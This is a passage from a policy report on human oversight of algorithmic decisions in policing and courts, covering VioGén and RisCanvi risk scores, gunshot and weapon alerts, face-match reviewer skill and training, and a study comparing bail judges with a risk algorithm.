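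People can complain about an output only if they know it exists. The New York Times found that the victims it interviewed in Spain rarely knew that an algorithm had been used in their cases. The 2025 instruction requires police to tell a woman her risk level and the main factors behind it, in a form that leaves a legal record. If an officer has wrongly recorded that her husband owns no weapons, she is then more likely to notice the mistake.

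### Power to raise a score but not to lower it

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén, the system behind these assessments, in 2007. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women. An officer answers questions about the violence, the aggressor and the victim, and software converts the answers into a risk level of low, medium, high or extreme. The software doesn't learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed.

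Protection is compulsory at every VioGén risk level. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers make occasional, discreet checks on the woman at the lowest levels, and at the highest they give her an alarm button and track the aggressor.

Under the instruction, officers make the final decision. They may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture, but they may not lower it. The rule makes sense because if officers wrongly lower a score, the woman may die, whereas an unnecessarily high score mainly takes up police time and subjects the aggressor to closer control.

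There is little evidence of how often police use this power. A 2014 study, cited by AlgorithmWatch, found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. A much later report by Australia's ABC News gives the same figure. According to The New York Times, the government has refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm, and Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) had to examine the system from outside. People outside the ministry therefore cannot easily check whether officers now disagree with the automatic result more often than they did in 2014.

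Officers may have agreed with the software in 95% of cases because it was usually right, but they also have a practical reason not to raise a score, since a higher score commits their own force to more work. If no new incident occurs, police must reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days, a high-risk case within seven and an extreme-risk case within 72 hours. Moving a case from medium to high therefore means more than four times as many reassessments. If the required protection exceeds what the unit can provide, the officer must also inform superiors and record the shortfall in the system.

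The power to raise a score has not been enough to prevent the deaths. The Human Rights Research Center, citing The New York Times, reports that at least 55 of 247 women killed after an assessment had been rated at negligible or low risk. ABC News later reported 274 killings and said dozens of these women had been assessed as at low or no risk. Officers could have raised those ratings, but we can't tell from the figures whether they missed a warning sign or had none to see. The counts also leave out any successful overrides. If an officer raised a score and the extra protection prevented an attack, the woman would appear never to have been in danger.

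The 2020 ruling illustrates what the ban on lowering scores is meant to prevent. The software rated the woman's risk as low, and the officers recorded it as "not appreciated", a level below low, without inquiring further. The 2025 instruction abolished that level and acknowledges that some women with this rating were later attacked, some of them seriously. The revision followed the October 2024 launch of VioGén-2, a new version of the system, and has not been in force long enough for the number of deaths to show whether it works.

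Police can still reduce a woman's protection in other ways. They decide how to answer the questions, and may redo the first form within 72 hours as they learn more. If no court measures are in force, they may also close a low-risk case when they have contacted the woman at least once and judge that the conditions for another attack are absent. They may close a medium-risk case without court measures if she repeatedly refuses protection. Since an auditor would find no lowered scores, they would also have to examine the closed cases.

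Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* explains that justice professionals make the final decision and may disagree with the tool. They seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measured how staff handled the tool's suggestions. Staff interviewed for Eticas' audit were confused about how the tool arrived at its results.

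The Catalan justice department told Ara (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*) that a 2023 external audit had found the tool robust. Government sources put its success rate at 75% to 80%. If that is the share of correct predictions, the tool is wrong about one prisoner in four or five, and staff who nearly always agree with it must be leaving many errors uncorrected.

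Even so, Catalonia would be wrong to copy the VioGén rule. If prison staff could only raise a score, they could keep a prisoner inside for longer but never correct a score that was too high. A raised VioGén score benefits the woman, whereas a raised RisCanvi score harms the prisoner, who may lose months of freedom. A one-way override is easiest to defend when the error it corrects is far worse than the opposite error and the people burdened by the extra caution can bear it. Where both errors are serious, an agency could allow overrides in both directions and require a second signature for the more dangerous one.

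### When disagreement takes more work than agreement

A reviewer with full power to override an output may still find it easier to accept it. Courts in several Chinese provinces use software that compares a judge's proposed sentence with those in similar past cases and issues a warning if the proposed sentence deviates too far. In Jiangsu province, senior judges also learn of large deviations. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that judges across the country had to consult an AI system and give written reasons if they rejected its recommendation.

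Judges in China are formally free to reject AI results. A December 2022 opinion from the Supreme People's Court says that these results are for reference only, that judges remain responsible for their decisions, and that users may stop using the technology at any time. But a judge who departs from the usual sentence has to write an explanation that a superior may read, which a judge who accepts it doesn't have to do.

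There are good reasons to require judges to explain unusual sentences in writing. A sentence far below the norm could be the result of a bribe, and written reasons give a defendant something to appeal against. But an unusual sentence isn't necessarily a mistake. If courts have punished drug couriers too harshly for years, a judge who sentences one fairly will set off a warning. If the judge responds by imposing a harsher sentence, it joins the cases used for comparison, and the next fair sentence will look even more unusual.

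American agencies impose a milder version of the same burden. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that operators document the reasons for every override and that agencies publish how often operators override and why. For systems that affect liberty, it also calls for complete audit trails. These records are valuable, but operators would have to give reasons only when they disagree with the output. Wisconsin's *Loomis* ruling instead requires judges to give reasons when they use a score.

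An agency could ask reviewers for a sentence of explanation whether they accept or reject an output. An examiner reviewing a face match, for example, would name the features that agree if accepting it, or those that differ if rejecting it. If there are too many outputs for this, the agency could require reasons for a random sample of acceptances. It should also tell reviewers that a reasonable override won't count against them if the outcome is bad, since any explanation they write could otherwise be used as evidence against them.

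### Reviewers who work for the vendor

Some reviewers work for the company that sells the system rather than for a public agency. ShotSpotter is a gunshot detection system sold by the American company SoundThinking. After the software classifies a sound, a company employee listens to the recording, looks at the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute. The employee can dismiss a sound the software labeled as gunfire, or change the label to gunfire if the software classified the sound as something else.

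These reviewers are fast and hear far more recordings than any police officer, but they know little about the street the sound came from. They also work for a company whose customers are police departments, which gives them good reason to send doubtful alerts. If they dismiss a real shooting, the police may find a body. If they send a false alert, officers search the block and leave, and the reviewer may never learn of the mistake because an empty street doesn't prove that nobody fired.

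A case in Rochester, New York, shows how a customer can also influence the result. In 2016, a police officer shot and wounded Silvon Simmons and said that Simmons had fired at him. ShotSpotter's software first classified the sounds as a helicopter, and company staff reclassified them as gunfire. After contact with the police, the company raised its count from three shots to four, and then to five. The officer had fired four times, so a fifth shot supported his account. A jury acquitted Simmons of trying to kill the officer, and the judge later threw out his conviction for possessing a gun.

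The case of Michael Williams in Chicago is less clear. In May 2020, the software labelled a sound as a firework and an employee changed it to a gunshot. Prosecutors charged Williams with murdering a passenger in his car, and he spent nearly a year in jail before they dropped the case for lack of evidence. The passenger had been shot, so the employee was probably right about the sound, but the recording could not establish who had fired.

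A police force that keeps the vendor's reviewers for their speed can still limit these risks by requiring the vendor to preserve the software's original classification alongside the employee's and to log every police request for a second analysis. Whoever does that analysis should not know what the police hope to find. Public bodies will mostly have to write such terms into their contracts, since even the EU's new oversight rules are unlikely to cover gunshot detectors.

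### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, software from the company Omnilert was checking camera footage for guns at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. It flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating a bag of Doritos outside the school. Statements by the company, the principal and the police give the following sequence:

1. Omnilert's staff looked at the image, thought that it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district's safety team.
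2. The district's safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon.
3. The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. The police later said that she had missed the cancellation.
4. The school's officer called the local precinct for support.
5. Armed officers arrived, pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

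The district's reviewers were skilled enough to reach the right answer quickly. They had authority over the alert but no control over the police response, because the principal's report went by a separate route. The superintendent said the system had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check. A count of the reviewers' decisions would support her because it would include a correct override, even though that override made no difference to what happened to Allen.

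An override works only if it stops the action. The district could have sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert and required each of them to acknowledge it. A police dispatcher could also have called the safety team before sending officers, and again while the officers were on their way. Letting the principal call the police at once, and giving the reviewer a direct line to the dispatcher, is safer than forbidding all calls until the review is complete. Such a ban would be dangerous because a principal who thinks a student has a gun can't be expected to wait. The district could test the safer design by running drills and timing how long a cancellation takes to reach the last officer.

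### One decision-maker or a panel

The events at Kenwood strongly support putting one person in charge. At least four people or teams handled the alert before the precinct heard of it, and none was responsible for the final result. A single decision-maker can act quickly and can't assume that a colleague has already checked. The public also knows whom to blame, which is one reason the Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to name officials who are publicly accountable for each system.

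But blame can distort the judgment of someone who carries it alone. The pretrial officer who opposed bond in rape cases knew they would be held responsible for a release. One agency in Riley's study responded to this pressure by printing a disclaimer on every report, which said that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect the opinion of anyone there. The disclaimer may have protected the staff, but it left judges with a recommendation that nobody at the agency was prepared to defend.

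A separate panel shares the blame for wrong decisions among its members and can combine different kinds of knowledge. A panel reviewing a face match might include an examiner who understands blurred images and a lawyer who asks what other evidence there is. Members from outside the investigation have less reason to want a particular answer. A panel that sees many cases can also notice repeated software mistakes that a detective with one case can't.

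But a panel takes time to assemble, and junior members may defer to the most senior one. A panel can also lack power. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

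The case for one named person is stronger when a decision is urgent, provided that person can stop the action and won't be punished for a reasonable mistake. A panel is more useful when the decision can wait or when someone contests it. The panel needs the power to reverse the decision and should also be able to suspend a tool that keeps failing. The EU's two-person rule for face matches falls between the two, since either reviewer can block the identification.

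### Matching the reviewer to the output

The time an agency has before it must act limits the choice of reviewer more than anything else. The harm from an error then determines how independent the review must be and how many people it needs. The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of output. It is a starting point for designing a review and does not restate any legal requirement.

| Output | Time to decide | Main harm if wrong | Who should be able to stop the action | Who should reconsider it |
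|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live face alert | Seconds to minutes | Police stop a stranger, or miss a wanted person | The officer at the scene | A supervisor, then an independent complaints body |
| Gunshot or weapon alert | Seconds | Armed police confront a bystander, or arrive too late | A trained reviewer with a direct line to the dispatcher, and the officers at the scene | A panel that includes nobody from the vendor |
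| Candidate list from a photo search | Hours to days | Arrest of a lookalike | Either of two examiners outside the investigation, or a supervisor who finds no corroboration | A judge, with the search disclosed to the defence |
| Domestic violence risk score | Hours | A victim goes without protection | The officer on duty, who may raise the score at once | A specialist, within days |
| Pretrial risk score | Hours to a few days | Needless jail, or a new crime | A judge | A judge at a prompt hearing with a defence lawyer |
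| Score used for sentencing or parole | Weeks to months | Months of unnecessary prison, or a new crime | A judge or parole board | An appeal court, or a reconsideration panel before the decision takes effect |
| Drafted police report | Hours | A false statement becomes evidence | The officer who was present | A supervisor or prosecutor with access to the recording |

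## The skill needed to check a face or fingerprint match

An agency that lets two examiners block a face match still has to find people who can tell a right match from a wrong one. Most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, with error rates of 20% to 30% in typical tests, and a candidate list makes the job harder.

### Why a wrong candidate looks right

UK police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. The search produces a list of the most similar images, and an operator checks them and passes any match to investigators. When the offender isn't on file, the people on the list are there only because they resemble him.

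People make many mistakes in matching faces, even when the wrong faces come from a pool much smaller than a national passport database. In a 1999 experiment by Vicki Bruce and colleagues, participants looked for a young man in an array of ten faces. They got about 30% of the arrays wrong, although the photographs were sharp and taken minutes apart. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used commercial software to pick the eight closest faces from more than a million Australian passport photographs. The 36 students they tested were wrong on 55% of the lists for adults and 61% of those for children.

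Ageing explains part of the difference, since the two photographs of each adult were almost ten years apart on average. But the students also did badly on lists that didn't contain the person, which ageing can't explain. White and colleagues attribute these mistakes to how well the software finds lookalikes.

A larger database probably contains closer lookalikes. In a second experiment, participants were slightly more accurate with non-white faces than with white ones (52% against 48%), the reverse of what earlier studies had found. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have had more white lookalikes to choose from. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test the explanation. Adding photographs to a police database improves the chance of finding a repeat offender, but if this explanation is right, it also makes the wrong faces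 shown to the reviewer more convincing when the offender isn't on file.

### Passport officers, trained examiners and students

White and colleagues' second experiment tested three groups. The 24 passport officers had little training in comparing faces, although staff in their role checked an average of 60 candidate lists a day. The seven facial examiners compared faces in detail when colleagues suspected fraud, and some of them gave evidence in court. The other 48 participants were students and members of the public. Everyone had up to 18 seconds to check each of 180 lists, half of which contained an older photograph of the target.

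The examiners answered 69.1% of the lists correctly, the passport officers 48.1% and the untrained people 47.6%. Anyone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers, but would never have caught a fraudulent applicant.

The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. When the list did not include the target, they correctly rejected it about 25 percentage points more often than the untrained people did. When the target was present, they chose a wrong face less often but missed the right one as often as everyone else. Making fewer wrong picks is useful in police work, where choosing a lookalike can lead to an arrest.

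The passport officers had served between two months and 26 years, and length of service did not predict their accuracy. Individual scores among the passport staff, including the examiners, ranged from 20% to 85%. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, had already found much the same on a simpler task. Officers compared a photograph with the person in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but they weren't the ones with the most experience or training.

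These error rates don't apply directly to a police force. An examiner in a robbery case may have hours to study a list, which should help, but most CCTV stills are less sharp than passport photographs. Matches were also far more common in the experiment than in passport work, where an estimated 1 application in 400 is fraudulent. Reviewers tend to miss rare events. The 2021 study *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare.

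### Super-recognisers

Psychologists call people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces without any training super-recognisers. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared them with professionals, students and software on a difficult face identification test. According to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), the professionals included examiners, who write reports for courts, and reviewers, who make quicker decisions on matters such as visa applications.

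Face examiners, super-recognisers and the best algorithm scored between 83% and 96%. The score is the chance that a participant rates a random pair of photographs of the same person as more alike than a random pair showing different people, so guessing would give 50%. Examiners, reviewers and super-recognisers all outperformed both the students and a group of fingerprint examiners, so a fingerprint bureau shouldn't assume its staff can check face matches. Individual scores varied widely.

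Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, ran a similar comparison using a 2018 proficiency test for practising examiners, set by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). The test had 13 pairs of photographs of the same person and seven pairs of different people. Participants rated each pair from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to 5 (extremely strong support for the same person), with 0 for inconclusive. The participants were 16 examiners, 37 super-recognisers and 106 novices, of whom 65 were London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. Nineteen laboratories also sent in joint answers from teams of two to seven people.

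The table shows these results alongside those for candidate lists. The super-recognisers' score on the lists comes from seven people whom Towler and colleagues tested separately.

| Group | Candidate lists answered correctly | Score on the ENFSI test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48% | 76% |
| Passport officers | 48% | not tested |
| Facial examiners | 69% | 91% |
| Super-recognisers | 76% | 88% |
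| Laboratory teams | not tested | 97% |
| Ten algorithms, on average | not tested | 88% |

Examiners and super-recognisers were about equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident claims that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no errors of that kind. They answered "inconclusive" on 9.1% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for the super-recognisers. They also took longer, averaging 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. Super-recognisers who worked for the police leaned more strongly towards "same person" than those from the general public, so police work alone had not made them cautious.

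The examiners made no confident false matches, but sixteen people judging seven pairs of different people made only 112 judgments, too few to rule out an error rate of one or two in a hundred. But Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found a similar contrast in confidence. Examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends.

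Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers screen candidate lists and pass likely matches to examiners. Super-recognisers work fast and rarely miss a face, and investigators can often rule out their false matches quickly. But this requires investigators to look for other evidence, and HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators in England and Wales didn't know they had to. A force that can't rely on its investigators to do this should have an examiner confirm every match before it reaches them.

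A force that wants super-recognisers must also decide who counts as one. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, found that researchers had no consistent way to define or identify them. Towler and colleagues invited only people who scored far above average on three tests, and recruited 24 after screening 1,600. At that rate, a force that tested 2,000 staff would find about 30.

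London's Metropolitan Police has had a super-recogniser unit for about a decade. Its founder, Mike Neville, obtained figures showing that the force put names to 10,431 images of unknown suspects in the year to March 2025, and that software accounted for only 2,126. In New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), he said police should spend more on staff and less on technology. The figures don't show how many of the names were correct, or how many came from officers who recognised someone they had met rather than officers who compared two photographs of a stranger, which is much harder.

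### What better algorithms change

The algorithms in these experiments are now out of date. The software White and colleagues used put the right person among the top eight candidates in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million police photographs. Algorithms now do much better in the main public evaluation, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* (The Conversation, February 2026) reports that the 16 leading algorithms each miss fewer than 1% of the people on file when false positives are held at 0.3%. In August, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm came first in most of the scenarios in NIST's latest results, including every type of search with police photographs.

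The 0.3% is the share of searches for people not on file that still return someone above a set level of similarity, so a reviewer shouldn't read it as the chance that a candidate is wrong. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) also covers searches with no such cut-off, which it classes as "investigation". The 0.3% doesn't apply to those searches, because they always return a fixed number of candidates, however good the algorithm is.

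False candidates can also be more common for some groups than for others. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm that police used to search the PND and found false positive rates of 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects, Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit. A test of reviewers that used mostly white faces would therefore be a poor measure of how well they reject many of the false candidates they are likely to see.

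People may still improve on a very good algorithm's results because they make different mistakes. Towler and colleagues found that, among pairs of faces belonging to different people, those the algorithms rated most alike tended weakly to be those humans rated least alike. Averaging the ratings of a human expert and an algorithm almost always gave a better result than averaging those of two human experts. Phillips and colleagues had reported the same advantage. The 2023 experiment by Towler and colleagues combined ratings that people had given independently, so its results don't apply to a reviewer who has already seen the software's ranking and may be swayed by it. These studies also don't show how much a human expert would improve on the best algorithms of 2026.

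### Short courses and long apprenticeships

Many organisations treat attending a course as proof that someone can compare faces. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) examined the materials for 11 such courses, mostly from police, passport and border agencies. All 11 taught facial anatomy and told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, but only two mentioned error rates.

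The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses and compared them with people who had received other instruction.

- Two online courses took about an hour each. Sixty students completed one or the other and did not improve more than 30 students who took a workplace safety course.
- A half-day course for staff at an Australian government agency had 204 participants, who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years. Their accuracy didn't improve on any of three tests, but 93% of them believed that it had.
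- A three-day course taught 32 officers and civilian staff at a UK police service to compare features in the way that forensic examiners do. They improved slightly on a standard test with good photographs. On a test that resembled their own casework, they scored 72% afterwards, and a control group of students scored 71%.

The casework images may have been too poor for detailed comparison to help. If so, the course taught a method that needs better photographs than the trainees would often have. An agency that judged the half-day course by its staff's opinions would have considered it a great success, which is a good reason to test trainees instead of asking what they thought of the course.

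Examiners may do better because of how they learn the job. They typically spend long periods working beside senior colleagues, who tell them when they are wrong and discuss particular features with them. A study by Andrew Dowsett and Mike Burton offers some support for this explanation, because people who had compared faces with a stronger partner were more accurate when they later worked alone. But examiners may also have been talented from the start and chosen the work for that reason. White and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations, and nobody has followed a group of recruits for long enough to find out which is right.

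Before hiring, an agency doesn't need to know whether this skill is natural or learned. People differ widely in it, and the differences are fairly stable from one test to another, so a test can identify strong candidates either way. Supervised practice with feedback then has a reasonable chance of improving them. A job title is a weaker guide than a test, because an "examiner" in one agency may have trained for years and in another may have taken a half-day course.

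### Fingerprint examiners

Searches of fingerprint databases also return lookalikes. In 2004, the FBI searched its database for a match to a print from a bag of detonators that Spanish police had found after the Madrid train bombings. The search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners concluded that the print was his, and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the unusual similarity between the two men's prints had contributed to the mistake, and that searching a very large database had made such a coincidence more likely.

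Trained fingerprint examiners appear to declare false matches rarely. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery et al., 2011), 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. For the pairs that came from different people, the researchers searched the FBI's database for close lookalikes. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of those comparisons. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners made that error at least once. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested, so their ordinary work may be less accurate.

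These figures are far better than the results for face examiners on candidate lists, but the tasks were very different. White and colleagues gave participants 18 seconds for eight faces and no option to call a list inconclusive. A fingerprint also changes much less over ten years than a face does. The Ulery study shows that, with long training, people can learn to reject lookalikes reliably when the evidence contains enough detail, and that they become cautious about declaring a match.

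### What existing qualifications prove

The nearest thing to an international standard for face reviewers comes from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), whose members include the FBI, the Metropolitan Police and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The topics in its training guidelines include facial anatomy, image processing, automated search systems and the law. FISWG also publishes a list of facial features to compare, which examiners can use with ACE-V, a method that the 2021 review *Forensic Facial Comparison* recommends. In ACE-V, one examiner analyses each image, compares the two and evaluates the result, and a second examiner then verifies it.

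A reviewer who follows this method can explain a decision to a court, whereas a super-recogniser relying on a quick impression cannot. But the FISWG training guidelines cite no research showing that the training they recommend improves accuracy, and the short courses that Towler and colleagues found ineffective followed those guidelines. A certificate from a compliant course shows only what the course covered, so the agency still has to find out whether the person can do the work.

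Proficiency tests measure performance more directly, and laboratories have given them to fingerprint examiners for decades. In a 1995 American test, 34 of 156 participants made at least one false identification. But tests are useful only if they are hard enough, and the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major commercial supplier, has said publicly that the forensic community favours easy ones. Laboratories have a reason to prefer easy tests, since defence lawyers can ask about a failed one.

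A short test also lets weak reviewers through. The ENFSI test has only seven pairs of different people. Someone who wrongly declares a match for one such pair in ten would get through all seven without a false match almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The test is still useful for comparing groups of examiners, but it's too short to be the only check on one person.

In England and Wales, a statutory code from the Forensic Science Regulator has applied since October 2023. Organisations that carry out the forensic activities it covers must show that their staff are competent, and fingerprint comparison requires accreditation to an international laboratory standard. The code applies only to the activities it defines, so it may not cover an operator who checks a candidate list to produce a lead. A police force could therefore have an accredited fingerprint bureau without ever having tested the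 staff who review face matches.

### What users of the UK police database know

Everyone who uses the Police National Database receives training from the College of Policing, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on the database's algorithm. But a 2026 Home Office survey, answered by 779 users (13% of those eligible), suggests that many don't get regular refreshers. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. About a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. A match is only intelligence that investigators may follow up.

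The response rate was so low that the figures may be too high or too low for users as a whole. Some respondents may also have forgotten a course they attended. The answers to the legal question are still worrying, because an officer who thinks a match is evidence may see no need to look for more.

A short course could fix this problem, even though short courses don't make people better at comparing faces. An officer can learn the legal status of a match in minutes, and an agency can check that knowledge with one question. An officer who answers correctly may still be unable to tell two similar men apart, so the agency needs to test legal knowledge and face comparison separately.

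### A specification for the reviewer

The following standard is for people who check candidate lists before the police treat anyone as a suspect. The research supports testing, feedback and repeated checks but doesn't give exact numbers, so the pass marks and periods here are starting points.

The entry test should have applicants work through at least 120 candidate lists, half of them without a match, over two sessions. The force should generate the lists with its own software and database, using images of the quality its detectives submit and faces from all the groups its searches cover. It must know the true answers from records that don't depend on the software. Applicants may answer "inconclusive" and should have as much time as in a real case.

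To pass, an applicant could wrongly accept a face on at most one of the 60 lists that contain no match. Someone who makes that mistake on one list in ten would then pass only about 1% of the time, while someone who makes it on one list in a hundred would pass about 88% of the time. The force also needs to set a minimum for matches found, perhaps half, because otherwise an applicant could pass by rejecting every face. Rank and years of service shouldn't exempt anyone from the test.

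**Training.** A short course should cover how the search works, how lenses and lighting alter a face, and why a match isn't evidence. The force should then give reviewers a written test on the material. New reviewers should next spend several months working beside an examiner who has done well on the entry test. They should record an answer to each practice case before learning the correct one, then discuss any features that misled them. They could review alone after passing a fresh version of the entry test, however many hours they have completed. Anyone who will give expert evidence in court needs the fuller training of a forensic examiner, even if they are a super-recogniser.

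Reviewers should take a new version of the test every year, which is how often ENFSI runs its own. No study shows how quickly the skill fades, so a force should test more often if scores fall. Anyone who fails should stop reviewing live cases until they pass. The force should also retest everyone when it changes its algorithm, because the new one may return different and more convincing lookalikes. UK forces will change algorithms when they move to the planned national system, for which the Home Office has chosen one from Idemia.

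## The skill needed to overturn a risk score

Other evidence can later prove that a face examiner accepted a wrong match, but a single risk score is much harder to prove wrong. If a tool estimates that a defendant has a 30% chance of a new arrest, the estimate could be right whether or not the defendant is arrested. A reviewer's skill at overturning scores can therefore be judged only over many cases, by how well their decisions separate people who go on to offend from people who don't.

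### What a reviewer can add

Risk tools leave plenty of room for improvement. Researchers often measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), which works like the scores in the face comparison tests. The AUC is the chance that a tool rated a random person who reoffended as higher risk than a random person who didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

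A reviewer can improve on the tool by knowing something that the tool doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a bail report with examples of such information. The tool gave the defendant 4 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest and 5 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, and recommended release with visits to the pretrial office. The report also described the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial officer wanted to override the recommendation with a harsher decision, citing a threat to other people, signs of mental illness, and the fact that the defendant was already on release for similar charges.

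Some of this information adds less than it seems to. The tool already counts whether someone is on pretrial release, so a judge who raises the risk for that reason alone counts the same fact twice. Other details are striking but predict very little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these noise, and their examples include a defendant's demeanour and a judge's own fatigue. A judge has to tell the useful facts from the noise.

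### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk-scoring tool recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of the 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the people the tool would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released.

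The researchers counted a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended as misconduct. They couldn't simply compare judges' misconduct rates, because a cautious judge who releases only the safest defendants will see less misconduct than a lenient one, whatever their skill. They therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

1. Calculate the share of defendants the judge releases, and the share of those released who commit misconduct.
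2. Find the score cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share of defendants.
3. Estimate what share of the people at or below that cut-off would commit misconduct if the court released them all.
4. Subtract this estimate from the judge's misconduct rate.

A positive result means the judge did worse than the algorithm. A judge who prefers a different cut-off but ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm gets a result of zero, so the method doesn't penalise anyone for being strict or lenient.

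The third step faces the selective labels problem, because judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota. Judges worked rotating shifts, so those on similar shifts received a similar mix of defendants, almost at random. Among people below a given cut-off, some judges released nearly everyone and others released far fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended a straight line through the points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released.

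The estimated misconduct rate was 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for the 84.5% whom the tool would have released. Suppose two judges each release 84.5% of their defendants. If the misconduct rate among those the first judge releases is 14.2%, she does worse than the algorithm but better than the 14.7% she could expect from releasing the same number of people at random. If the second judge's rate is 16%, it is worse than both.

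At this release rate, the algorithm can only choose which 15.5% of people to detain, so it beats chance by just 0.9 percentage points. A judge who does more than a point worse than the algorithm therefore does worse than chance.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the same release rates, misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the abstract of the published study (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), while the more detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper.

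The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm is firmer than the estimate that 69% did worse than chance. Its margin of error is about 12 points, compared with about 28. Both estimates also depend on the straight line. If the researchers had ignored the rota and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers also extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge. Even under the assumption most favourable to the judges, that everyone this judge detained would have committed misconduct, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

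The researchers also point out that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate among those released than the judges achieved, 14.7% against 15.9%. But more people would have committed misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, so about 132 of every 1,000 defendants committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would raise that to 147. A city might still accept 15 more such people to keep 170 out of jail, but that is a choice about the cut-off and has nothing to do with the judges' skill.

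The judges also had little chance to learn anything the tool had missed. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended. Judges who question defendants and hear from a defence lawyer might do better, or they might only gather more irrelevant information.

The method is more informative about judges as a group than about individual judges. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With 500 people, chance alone could move a misconduct rate of 15% by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show reliably how each one performed. A court therefore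 couldn't decide which judges may override the tool just by looking up their results.

### Experience did not identify the better judges

To find out what the better judges had in common, the researchers put every judge whose probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90% into a high-skill group. This generous standard may have included some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm, but the group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's. The remaining judges' rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's.

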